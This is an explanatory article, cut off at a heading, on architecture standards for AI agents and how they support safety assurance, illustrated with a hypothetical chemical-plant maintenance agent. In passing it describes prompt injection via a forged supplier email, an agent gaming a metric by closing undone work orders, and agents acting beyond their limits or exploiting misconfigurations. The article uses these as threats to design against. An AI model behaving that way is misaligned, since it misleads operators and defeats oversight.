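# Architecture standards for agentic AI systems and their role in safety assurance

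## What an architecture standard for AI agents is

An architecture standard for AI agents is a document that sets rules for which components an agent has, how they connect and what each may do. An AI agent is a system in which a model, today usually a large language model, pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that read from or change the world outside it. A rule might require that a person approve every payment above some amount, or that the part of the agent that reads incoming mail hold no passwords. As of December 2026, most documents with such rules are drafts or voluntary guidance. Nobody can fully predict what a model will do, and much of the interest in these documents comes from the hope that a well-chosen structure around the model will keep its mistakes from causing serious harm.

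### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Other software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) breaks the loop into smaller steps. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored memory and the results of earlier steps, shortening the history if it is too long. The model answers with text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as searching a database or sending a message. The software picks the request out of the text, checks it against a list of permissions and sometimes asks a person. Then it runs the tool, adds the result to the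 history and starts the next turn. It keeps a record of the run so that someone can resume or inspect it later.

Liu calls all this surrounding software the harness. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "scaffolding software" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

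The model has no direct contact with the outside world and can only request tool calls. Ordinary software sits between the request and its effect, which matters for safety because a designer can decide what that software lets through. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, each with a design question. The fifth is "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" The layers are Liu's own scheme, and no standards body has adopted them, but they make it easy to see what can go wrong when a part is missing. Without a cap on the number of turns, an agent can run forever. Without permission checks, it can destroy a user's files, and without a saved record, nobody can reconstruct what it did.

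The harness also affects how well an agent works. Liu cites an early demonstration in which software that ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its accuracy on a programming test from 48.1% to 95.1%. The stronger GPT-4 scored lower without such a loop. The result is weak evidence about safety because it comes from a coding test on an outdated model, but it suggests that an agent should not be judged by its model alone.

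### The example: a maintenance agent in a chemical plant

A hypothetical chemical plant runs a maintenance agent. The agent reads data from sensors on the plant's equipment and emails from suppliers of spare parts. It writes work orders, which tell technicians what to repair and when. It can also propose new settings for a pump that normally runs at 6 bar, and an operator in the control room accepts or rejects each proposal.

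The plant also has a hard-wired trip. A pressure switch on the pipe is wired directly to the circuit that powers the pump's motor. At 10 bar, the switch opens and the pump stops. The trip contains no model, takes no instructions from the agent, and would work the same way without it.

### Architecture and reference architecture

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish an international standard for describing architectures, *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (2022), usually known by its number, 42010. It defines architecture as the "fundamental concepts or properties of an entity in its environment", together with the principles that govern how people build and change it. For an agent, this means its components, their connections and the rules on what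 each may do. In the plant, the architecture lets the agent propose a pump setting but not apply one.

42010 separates an architecture from an architecture description, which is the document that expresses it. All its requirements concern how to write and organise descriptions, not the system itself. An engineer could follow 42010 faithfully while documenting a plant in which the agent controls the pump directly and there is no trip. ISO/IEC/IEEE also note that the standard does not explicitly address whether a description is complete, although consistency checks can catch some gaps. If the plant's diagram leaves out an old service account through which the agent can write to the pump controller, the diagram may well still conform, so an inspector has to compare it with the running system.

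A reference architecture is a general architecture for a class of systems, from which engineers derive particular designs. For example, a company with twenty plants might draw up one for all its maintenance agents and let each plant fill in its own pumps and sensors. A companion project, 42042, will set requirements for developing, using and describing reference architectures, according to the scope on the British Standards Institution's page *Enterprise, systems and software — Reference architectures*. Its intended users include organisations that need to make a reference architecture mandatory, and artificial intelligence is the first field listed. In mid-2026, ISO's page of the same title still listed the project as a draft, at the stage where voting by ISO's members closes.

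Standards 42010 and 42042 provide a shared vocabulary and a format for describing architectures. They don't specify which parts the plant's agent needs, but newer documents do name the parts.

### Four kinds of standard

Several kinds of standard could apply to the same agent. A practical way to tell them apart is by what an inspector would examine.

| Kind of standard | What the inspector looks at | At the plant | What could still be wrong |
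|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Components, connections and access rights | Whether any route lets the agent write to the pump controller | The agent writes bad work orders, which it has permission to do |
| Performance | Test results | How often false instructions in test emails change the agent's proposals | A real email differs from the test emails |
| Process | Records of how the team developed the system | The analysis of possible accidents, and reviews of each change | The team followed every step and chose a poor design |
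| Management system | How the company runs its work | Who answers for the agent, and how managers review incidents | The policies are good and the agent holds an administrator's password |

*Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, sorts standards differently. It puts process and management standards together and adds groups for terminology, measurement, and interfaces between products. It has no group for architecture. Interface standards come closest because they also concern connections, but they aim to make products work together, which products can do even when one has far too much access to the other.

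The best-known management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which OIML's *International Standards on AI* describes as setting requirements for establishing and improving an AI management system within an organisation. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) argues that a company can satisfy a framework like this while its agent still lacks meaningful controls at the moment it acts. Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO documents rather than a clause-by-clause review and reports no audit of actual companies, so the argument is about what such standards are for. It still seems right, because an auditor who checks whether a company assigns responsibility for its agents has no particular reason to check which passwords those agents hold. Performance standards leave a similar gap. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) points out that tests show whether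 outcomes were good and governance documents define what a company should allow, but neither identifies where in the system a rule is applied to a particular action.

A serious objection to architecture standards comes from the standards bodies' own drafting rules. ISO/IEC (2021) tell drafters to write requirements in terms of performance whenever possible and to avoid prescribing a design. For example, requiring a table to have four wooden legs prescribes a design, while requiring it to pass a stability and strength test leaves the maker free to invent a better table. On this view, "the agent shall have a separate approval component" prescribes a design, just as the requirement for four wooden legs does.

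But the same rules also offer a defence of architecture standards. ISO/IEC forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify it reasonably quickly, and they acknowledge that performance rules can lead to long and costly testing. Both points apply fairly well to agents. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to hidden instructions. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which small choices in benchmark design caused agents' performance to be overestimated or underestimated by up to 100% in relative terms. Checking whether the plant agent's account can write to the pump controller is much easier.

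An architecture standard could still freeze today's designs. When a standard has to name a material, ISO/IEC advise also allowing any other material "proved to be equally suitable". An agent standard could similarly allow other designs, but the developer would have to prove that the alternative is as good, which would bring back some of the testing problem that the architecture rule was meant to avoid.

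### "Shall", "should" and the law

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which must be objectively verifiable and which anyone claiming to conform to the standard must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. A plant must therefore meet "the agent shall not have write access to the pump controller" to claim conformity, but it can ignore "the agent should run on its own server" and still make that claim. ISO and IEC also ban subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" from requirements. "The agent shall be adequately isolated" would fail for the same reason, since two inspectors could disagree about it with no objective way to settle it.

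The word "shall" in a standard does not create a legal duty. ISO/IEC state that a standard by itself obliges nobody to follow it, but a law or contract can create the obligation by referring to the standard. The chemical plant might therefore follow an agent standard by choice, because a customer's contract requires it, or because a regulator does. The consequences of ignoring the standard would be very different in these three cases, even though its text could be identical.

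### Safety, security and the words for checking them

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as too much pressure in a pipe. Safety means the risk of harm is acceptably low, whether from an accident, a fault or an attack. Security is protection against deliberate attacks, such as a forged email from a supplier. The two overlap at the plant, because a forged email could lead to a pump setting high enough to burst a pipe.

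Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main product is often a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in a stated environment. In the plant's safety case, the argument might be that no action by the agent can push the pipe past its limit, and the evidence might include the trip's wiring diagram and test records.

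Conformity assessment is the narrower job of checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements. In certification, an independent body states in writing that it has found conformity, often by issuing a mark or label, as Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning Signal From Noise* (2023) explains. A certificate covers only what the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, applies to a company's management system, so the company's agent could still be dangerous.

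### What could go wrong at the plant

NIST sorts the security risks that come from an agent's model into three groups: attacks through data the model learns from or reads, backdoors planted in the model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

Supplier emails expose the plant to the first group. Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a message saying that the new seals tolerate 12 bar and the agent should raise the pump setting to match. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors for them and hires outside testers to try them, but warns that even together these measures are no guarantee. An architectural rule could instead require that the component reading emails have no means of proposing pump settings. The email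 may still fool the model, but the rule limits what the model can do as a result. If a bad proposal gets through and the operator accepts it, the trip stops the pump at 10 bar.

Rules of this kind apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. They also make other controls simpler. For example, Koch observes that restricting a purchasing agent to approved vendors is far easier when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

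Problems in the third group can occur without an attacker. Suppose managers judge the agent by how many work orders are still open, and it starts closing orders for repairs that nobody has done. A rule that only technicians can close orders would stop this. Or suppose the system crashes just after the agent orders a replacement valve, and the agent orders another when the system restarts. Liu recommends designing any tool that changes shared records so that running it twice doesn't duplicate the effect, and an inspector can test for that.

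Sensors can also fail. If the pump's pressure sensor reads 2 bar too low, even a sound agent will propose raising the pressure. The trip protects the pipe only if it has its own sensor. If the agent and the trip both rely on the faulty sensor, a single fault defeats two safeguards that the safety case counted separately. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Architecture rules suit this problem well because an inspector can trace the wires to check that the sensors are separate.

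They help much less when an action is plausible and permitted but wrong. For example, the agent might send a technician to open a section of pipe that is still at 6 bar. The agent is permitted to write that work order, and the pressure trip won't activate because 6 bar is below its limit, though it is enough to injure someone. A standard could require a second person to check such orders, but whether the agent writes good ones in the first place depends on the model and has to be tested.

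Even the trip protects against only one hazard. If the pump supplies cooling water to a reactor, stopping it protects the pipe but lets the reactor heat up, so the plant's engineers have to know what else depends on the pump before they count the trip as a safeguard.

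## The standards published and in draft, and the parts they require

By December 2026, China had published detailed technical requirements for AI agents, IEEE had at least five architecture projects under way but no finished standard, and the United States had issued voluntary guidance. The documents describe fairly similar sets of parts for an agent. They give many reasons for standardising those parts but rarely cite preventing harm.

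### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since September 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't refer to a new kind of system. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, report that the department's order covers emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not legal language or historical records. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the institute's old AI topic page under a new title, and it still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

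NIST's centre for AI standards has also been renamed, from CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). The new name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The "SI agents" in that document are ordinary AI agents. One of the IEEE projects also uses the abbreviation SI, but for "scientific intelligence".

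### Who is writing what

The broadest IEEE project is P3709, *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. P3945, *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, is closest to the chemical plant. The other three are narrower. P3794, *Standard for Technical Requirements of Knowledge Management Agents*, concerns agents that manage an organisation's knowledge. P3225.01, *Standard for Reference Architecture of Blockchain-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent*, concerns agents built on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly. P4117, *Standard for Scientific Intelligence Systems Reference Architecture*, concerns AI systems for research in fields such as biomedicine, new materials and meteorology.

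All five projects have the status "Active PAR". A working group may start writing a standard once IEEE's standards board approves its project authorisation request (PAR). For each project, IEEE's public page gives a title, a short scope and some names and dates. Galpin (2026), in *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter*, adds a one-sentence purpose for P4117. These sources contain no requirements, so they do not support a claim that P3709 requires, for example, human approval of payments.

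China is further along. Each Chinese standard has a code that indicates whether it is mandatory. GB means a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, GB/Z a guidance document, and T/ a group standard, which an association publishes for voluntary use. The best-known Chinese agent standard, GB/Z 185-2026, is a series on connecting agents from different makers. As guidance, it is not binding by itself. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) describes how a state standards institute and more than 70 companies wrote it.

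The series almost certainly has seven parts, although news reports differ on the number. Zhao (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua that cites the market regulator, counts seven. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight but names only seven subjects, which match the seven parts that the ministry lists. The publication date is less certain, because Xinhua reported the release on 26 June, while PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for part 2, carries the date 22 May.

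The most detailed public text is T/ZGCSC 031-2026, a group standard from the Zhongguancun Smart City Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance titled *Technical requirements for construction of agents* (2026). Its many drafters include China Unicom, China Mobile, the State Information Center and several universities. The China Software Industry Association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* in 2025. Drafters have been working since April 2026 on a guidance document for agents in government, NDLS's *Artificial intelligence-Technical requirements for government intelligent agent system*.

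China is also preparing a binding standard. In June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one that will set basic security requirements for agent applications. The agent standard has an 18-month deadline, which would fall at the end of 2027. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese standard setters have also published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with tools.

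The main American effort is a programme that NIST launched in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (NIST, 2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) describes the programme's planned guidelines as voluntary. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The catalogue sets out terms for other standards to use and doesn't prescribe a design.

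The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, works on agents in two of its study groups. Study Group 17, which handles security, described its programme in ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), a letter to two joint committees of ISO and IEC, including SC 42, the committee for AI. The letter is not evidence that SC 42 has its own agent architecture project. A separate ITU work item is titled *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*. Study Group 21 has concentrated on what agents can do. ITU's *AI Agents* includes F.748.46 (2025), which sets functional requirements for agents' perception, memory and planning, along with methods for testing and rating them.

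| Document | Issuer | Scope | Stated aim | Status and date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3709 | IEEE | Technical framework for agentic AI | "Commercial utilization" | Project approved 10 September 2025 | None yet |
| P3945 | IEEE | Architecture for industrial agents | Scalable, secure and reliable operation of several agents | Project approved 12 February 2026 | None yet |
| P3794 | IEEE | Reference architecture for knowledge-management agents | None in the scope | Project approved 4 November 2025 | None yet |
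| P3225.01 | IEEE | Reference architecture for blockchain-based agents | None in the scope | Project approved 28 May 2025 | None yet |
| P4117 | IEEE | Reference architecture for scientific AI systems | Collaboration and faster adoption | Project approved 14 May 2026 | None yet |
| GB/Z 185-2026, seven parts | China's market regulator and standards administration | Connecting agents across makers and platforms | Interoperability, trusted identity, traceability | Published by June 2026 | Guidance |
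| T/ZGCSC 031-2026 | Zhongguancun Smart City Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance | Building general-purpose agents | Quality in real use | In effect since 13 June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Project 20263116-Q-252 | Standardization Administration of China | Security of agent applications | Security, from the title | Ordered 27 June 2026 | Mandatory once published |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Programme of guidelines, protocols and research | Confidence, security, interoperability, US dominance | Launched 17 February 2026 | Voluntary |
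| Key Practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | Incidents while training and evaluating agents | Preventing and handling unauthorised behaviour | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Voluntary |
| Agentic AI security and trust programme | ITU | Security standards for agents | Security and trust | Under way in July 2026 | Voluntary |

### What the documents are for

Security is the most common aim in the table, followed by interoperability, which lets products from different makers work together. The case for interoperability is largely commercial. According to Zhao, common rules for agents will let Chinese companies reuse standard components, write less custom software and bring products to market sooner. NIST worries that adoption will stall without interoperability and confidence in agents' reliability. IEEE also has a separate interoperability project, the *Standard for Interoperability Specification for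 Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems*.

Traceability, the ability to find out later which agent did what, matters most in GB/Z 185, which gives each agent a unique identity code. Procurement is an explicit aim only of IEEE's *Standard for Classification and Maturity Assessment of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, a companion to P3945 that will define maturity levels buyers can refer to when they order an agent.

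None of the eleven documents and programmes in the table gives safety, in the sense of a low risk of harm, as its main aim, though two come close. The Chinese ministry writes of guiding the "innovative, safe, and orderly development of the industry", but the security measures it describes concern identity and access. The Chinese word in such texts, 安全, can mean either safety or security, so translations need care. The chapter of T/ZGCSC 031 with that word in its title covers encryption, prompt injection, privacy and unlawful content, but not physical injury.

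The other close case is the American *Key Practices*, which is about "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent at the plant that closed work orders for repairs nobody had done would probably qualify. But if it raised a pump setting because of a forged email, that would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. The definition therefore leaves out some safety failures. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although the agencies note that it may also suit those that deploy them.

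The count is weak evidence of what the IEEE standards will finally contain, because a two-sentence scope can leave out safety even if the finished standard has a chapter on it. Still, the stated aims affect what drafters work on first, and interoperability and safety can conflict. A common interface makes it easier to connect the plant's agent to the work-order system, but also to the pump controller, so somebody has to decide that the agent shouldn't be connected to the controller.

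### Parts inside an agent and parts around it

P3794's scope divides an agent into internal modules. It names four, for memory, planning, tool orchestration and action, and mentions others without naming them. It doesn't define the four, but their names have fairly settled meanings. In the plant's agent, the memory module would hold the pump's repair history. The planning module would work out that a worn seal calls for a spare part and a technician. The tool orchestration module would choose the parts catalogue first and then the work-order system, and the action module would write the order. None of the four is for checking or approving actions, though one of the unnamed modules could be.

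GB/Z 185.1, the part of the Chinese series on overall architecture, divides up the surroundings instead. The ministry describes five domains:

- The user domain starts tasks and receives results.
- The agent domain holds the agents, which maintain their identities and descriptions, authenticate each other, interact and reach tools.
- The management service domain provides identities, credentials and authentication.
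- The interconnection service domain keeps agents' descriptions, helps agents find each other and routes their messages.
- The resource access domain provides access to tools and other outside resources.

The remaining parts of the series specify the details of identity, discovery, interaction and tool use. In the ministry's account, the agent domain contains no planner or memory, so an agent could be properly placed in its domain, with valid credentials, and still plan badly. This omission follows from the purpose of the series. A company that wants to connect its agents to a supplier's needs to identify the supplier's agents and send them messages, but may not care how they plan. GB/Z 185.1 and P3794 therefore cover separate matters, and a plant could need both.

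P3945 places agents within a factory. Its scope "maps IEC 62264 compliant devices and systems to interoperable intelligent agents". IEC 62264 is an international standard for linking a manufacturer's business systems with its control systems, and sorts activities into levels. Level 0 is the physical process, which is the liquid in the pipe at the plant. Level 1 covers sensing and manipulating the process, and level 2 covers monitoring and controlling it. Level 3 covers managing operations, such as production schedules and maintenance, and level 4 covers business planning, including purchasing.

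The maintenance agent works across these levels. It reads sensor data from level 1 and supplier emails that belong with purchasing at level 4. It writes work orders at level 3 and proposes settings for a controller at level 2. Drawing the agent on the map is useful because it shows a path from an outsider's email at level 4 almost down to the pump.

But the levels describe what a system does and don't control access to it. The mapping could even blur a boundary, because if the pump controller becomes an agent too, a change of pressure might look on a diagram like a message between two agents. The plant would have to decide which agents may send the controller commands and which may only read data from it. IEEE's scope includes "interaction as well as data-flow patterns", so the standard may cover this, but nobody outside the working group can tell yet.

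### What T/ZGCSC 031 requires

The Chinese group standard, whose full text is public, divides an agent's abilities into perception, memory, decision, interaction and execution. It also sets requirements for reliability, usability, security and explainability.

Nearly every clause contains 应, the Chinese counterpart of "shall". Many say "shall support" or "shall be able to", which requires the agent to have a feature but leaves some room for not using it. Others are firmer. The clause on tools requires a person to confirm calls to high-risk tools and forbids the agent from running them automatically without the user's authorisation. Tools that handle files or system commands must run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access. The agent must also record the whole chain of tool calls, and authorised users must be able to pause it, take over or force it to stop when it departs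 from what they expected.

An inspector could check these clauses fairly easily. Other clauses would violate ISO and IEC's ban on subjective wording. For example, the standard requires the user interface to be simple and intuitive, and the agent to run without failure for as long as its application needs. It supplies no test methods for checking whether an agent meets such requirements.

Applied to the plant, the five abilities look like this:

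| Part | Its work at the plant | What could go wrong | A matching requirement in T/ZGCSC 031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads sensors and supplier emails | A pressure sensor fails | Detect abnormal states and warn staff or start a planned response |
| Memory | Keeps pump data sheets and notes on current jobs | Notes on one pump end up in a job on another | Keep the short-term memories of different tasks separate |
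| Decision | Works out which repairs to order | The first plan it thinks of is dangerous | Assess candidate plans, including their risks, before acting |
| Interaction | Exchanges data with operators and the work-order system | An impostor's software poses as the work-order system | Encrypt connections and authenticate the other side |
| Execution | Writes work orders and proposes pump settings | It sends a technician to open a pipe under pressure | Get a person's confirmation before using high-risk tools |

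The last row depends on what counts as high risk. T/ZGCSC 031 doesn't define the term. It refers to a national standard on assessing risk management, and gives file operations and system commands as examples of tools that need a sandbox. A work-order form resembles neither, so the plant's own hazard analysis has to put it on the plant's list of high-risk tools. Otherwise, no one has to confirm the order to open the pipe.

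One memory clause could cause harm at the plant. It requires the agent to detect conflicts between long-term memory, which holds lasting knowledge, and short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task. The agent must point out the conflict and then give priority to short-term memory. This makes sense when a user changes their mind halfway through a job. But if long-term memory holds a data sheet that limits the seals to 10 bar, and the forged supplier email claims they tolerate 12, the agent would use the false figure because the email belongs to the current task.

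Other clauses offer some protection. The agent has to flag the conflict, so an operator may notice it, and check for conflicts again before it changes long-term memory. It must also detect prompt injection and block it, refuse it or switch to a safer way of working. But no known detector catches every attack, and an email that simply states a wrong number may contain nothing that looks like an instruction. A better rule for the plant would rank information by its source, so that even a newer email could never override a data sheet.

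A further clause confines the agent's decisions and actions to preset rules and permissions. It requires a "boundary constraint mechanism" but does not specify where the mechanism sits. To keep the agent away from the pump controller, the plant could remove the agent's write access to the controller or add a line to the model's instructions telling it not to touch the pump. Removing write access is far stronger because it works even when the model ignores its instructions, but an inspector might have trouble rejecting a plant that only added the line.

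### What dividing an agent into parts buys

Engineers can't do much with the requirement "the agent shall not cause a burst pipe" until they trace how a bad pressure setting could come about. Perception might deliver a reading that is too low, memory might hold the wrong limit, the decision part might choose a poor plan, or execution might send a good proposal to the wrong pump. Each fault calls for a different remedy. A second sensor helps with the low reading but not with the wrong pump, which might call for a check that the pump number on the proposal matches the one on the job.

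The division also settles who does the work. The company that supplies the model and the company that installs the plant's sensors can't vouch for each other's work, but with a shared list of parts, a contract can give each of them requirements it can meet. The list also makes gaps easier to spot. If no part is designed to detect that a technician is about to open a pressurised pipe, the engineers can see the omission before anyone gets hurt.

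Separate modules can also make a system easier to change. T/ZGCSC 031 requires modules that a company can deploy and upgrade separately, with clear records of how they depend on each other. When the plant replaces its work-order software, it should have to recheck only the connection to that software and whatever depends on that connection.

### When the parts share a model

These benefits depend on the parts operating separately, which they may not do in an agent built on a language model. The email, the sensor readings and the stored notes all reach the same model in one prompt. If the software then has the model review its own plan, the same component handles perception, decision and checking. Upgrading the model changes all three at once, so all three need rechecking.

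T/ZGCSC 031 requires the agent to be able to check the quality of its own process, results or internal state, but no clause requires the check to use a separate model or separate information. The clause on recording dependencies may help a little, since an inspector could reasonably expect the record to mention that two modules share a model.

Some simple arithmetic shows why sharing matters. The chance that a bad proposal gets past a checker is

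P(planner makes a bad proposal) × P(checker misses it, given that the planner made it).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner makes a bad proposal once in 100 cases and that the checker missed one bad proposal in 20 in tests. Multiplying these rates means one bad proposal gets through in every 2,000 cases, provided the checker catches the planner's mistakes as reliably as it caught those in the tests. If the forged email misleads both, the checker might miss nine in 10 of the planner's bad proposals. Nine in every 1,000 cases would then get through, eighteen times as many. A checker based on another company's model might do better, but it could well make the same mistake if it reads the same email.

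The line between perception and planning matters less if one model does both. The boundary between the model and the software that acts on its requests is much firmer, because that software can check permissions, run the sandbox and carry out a stop command without using a model. P3794's tool orchestration module could fall on either side of this boundary, and a standard that only names the module doesn't specify which. Software that enforces a list of permitted tools protects against the model's errors, but a module in which the model itself chooses the tool does not.

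Diagrams can also leave out connections that an agent discovers for itself. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to assume, when designing their security, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend mapping and restricting possible channels for unauthorised communication, limiting network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.

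Engineers at the plant can test whether the system's components are separate by making a copy of the system and replacing its model with a program that requests every tool it can find and approves every plan it reviews. The permission check should still refuse access to the pump controller, and the trip should still stop the pump at 10 bar. Any safeguard that fails this test depends on the model's behavior.

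## Identity, delegated authority and connections to tools

Software can refuse the plant agent access to the pump controller only if it can identify which program is making the request. When the agent works for someone, the software must also identify that person, because a supervisor may be allowed to order parts that a trainee is not. Companies already identify employees by personal accounts, and ordinary programs by service accounts. Neither kind of account suits agents well, because one agent may act for dozens of people in a day and pass some of the work to other agents.

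### From a person to a tool

Suppose a maintenance supervisor asks the plant's agent to order a new seal for the pump. The agent passes the purchase to a sub-agent that handles orders, and the sub-agent uses the supplier's ordering tool. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a draft paper from an industry group, describes how authority should travel along such a chain. At the plant, it would work roughly like this:

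1. The plant gives each agent an identity of its own, separate from the supervisor's (identification).
2. The agent proves its identity, for example by signing a message with a secret key (authentication).
3. The plant's identity server issues a token, a signed digital pass that names both the supervisor and the agent acting for her (delegation).
4. The agent exchanges this token for a narrower one, which lets the sub-agent order the seal and do nothing else.
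5. The ordering tool checks who is asking, what they want to do, what it affects and conditions such as the time, then accepts or refuses the order (authorisation).
6. The token stops working after a set period, such as 15 minutes (expiry).
7. If something goes wrong sooner, the plant cancels the delegation and every token derived from it (revocation).

The Coalition requires only part of this. A delegated permission must never exceed what the delegator may do, and software must check permissions at every handover and again at the tool. Without the final check, anyone who reached the sub-agent by another route could place orders freely. The Coalition only recommends that permissions shrink at each handover, that organisations limit the length of a chain, and that revocation apply to all later tokens. A system could therefore meet the requirements even if the first agent passed all its permissions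 to the sub-agent.

Revocation is the hardest step to get right. If the ordering tool accepts any token with a valid signature without checking whether the plant has cancelled it, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. That is at most 15 minutes for a 15-minute token, but a key with no expiry date could work for years. Revocation also does not undo earlier actions, so the plant would still have to cancel or return a seal that the supplier had already shipped.

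The Coalition scales these controls to the risk. An agent that answers public questions needs little more than a narrow, short-lived account, while a capable agent that handles money or administers systems needs the full chain and human involvement. The Coalition's high-risk examples also include personal data, but none involves physical injury, so the plant would have to add that risk itself.

### What the agent may do for a particular person

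The Coalition's principles lead to a simple rule for delegated work:

effective permission = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means intersection: an action is allowed only if it appears in all three sets. With invented limits, the seal order looks like this:

| | Suppliers | Spending | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor may use | All approved suppliers | Up to €5,000 | Work orders, staff rosters |
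| The agent may use | All approved suppliers | Up to €1,000 | Work orders, sensor data |
| The task needs | The approved supplier that stocks the seal | Up to €300 | None |
| Effective permission | That supplier | Up to €300 | None |

The rule matters most when the person has less authority than the agent. Suppose a technician with a limit of €100 asks for the same seal, which costs €240. The intersection is now €100, so the tool should refuse. If it checks only the agent's limit of €1,000, it lets the technician spend more than he is authorized to.

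The Coalition also gives each agent some rights of its own. The plant's agent might use these for hourly sensor readings that nobody requested, where no person's permissions apply. The two kinds of rights have to stay separate, because software that combined them would let the agent use its own rights whenever the technician's didn't cover an action.

A spending limit on each order doesn't limit the number of orders. Twenty orders of €300 come to €6,000, more than the supervisor herself may spend on one order. The token for this task should therefore stop working after one order.

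Somebody also has to decide what the task needs. If the model sets the limits after reading a supplier's email, the email can influence them. It would be safer for ordinary software to take the part number from the plant's own parts list and the price limit from the supervisor's request. OAuth is a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. It traditionally describes permissions in broad terms, such as "purchasing", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token describe a specific operation, such as buying one seal for up to €300.

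### How agents get access in practice

Many agents have nothing like this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people giving their personal and work credentials to agents as a "common pattern". If the supervisor did this, the supplier's records would show that she placed the order. The intersection would also be the same as her own permissions, so the agent could do everything she can, including reading the staff rosters. Running an agent on her laptop under her user account would have a similar effect.

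Another shortcut is to give the agent a long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that opens a service to any program that presents it. NIST warns that such keys often grant broad access and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An API key also doesn't prove who is using it. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key that only the rightful user holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

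NIST's post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field, and gives no figures. It is decent evidence that specialists repeatedly encounter these practices, but it doesn't show what share of deployed agents have their own identities and limited credentials. It also describes many vendors building registries and credentials for agents, but not how many companies use them.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project opened in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which contained questions about how to identify and authenticate agents and how to issue and revoke their keys. That paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent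 Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST then promised a post on principles for agents' identity and authorisation, and *Design Tenets* followed on 27 October. As a blog post, it sets no requirements that an inspector could use to certify a plant.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis to help settle the project's scope and decide whether a demonstration would be the best output. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the initial plan excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may include them. NIST's work could therefore help the plant control its own agent well before it helps the plant deal with an unfamiliar agent offering to sell it seals.

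### Identity across companies: GB/Z 185

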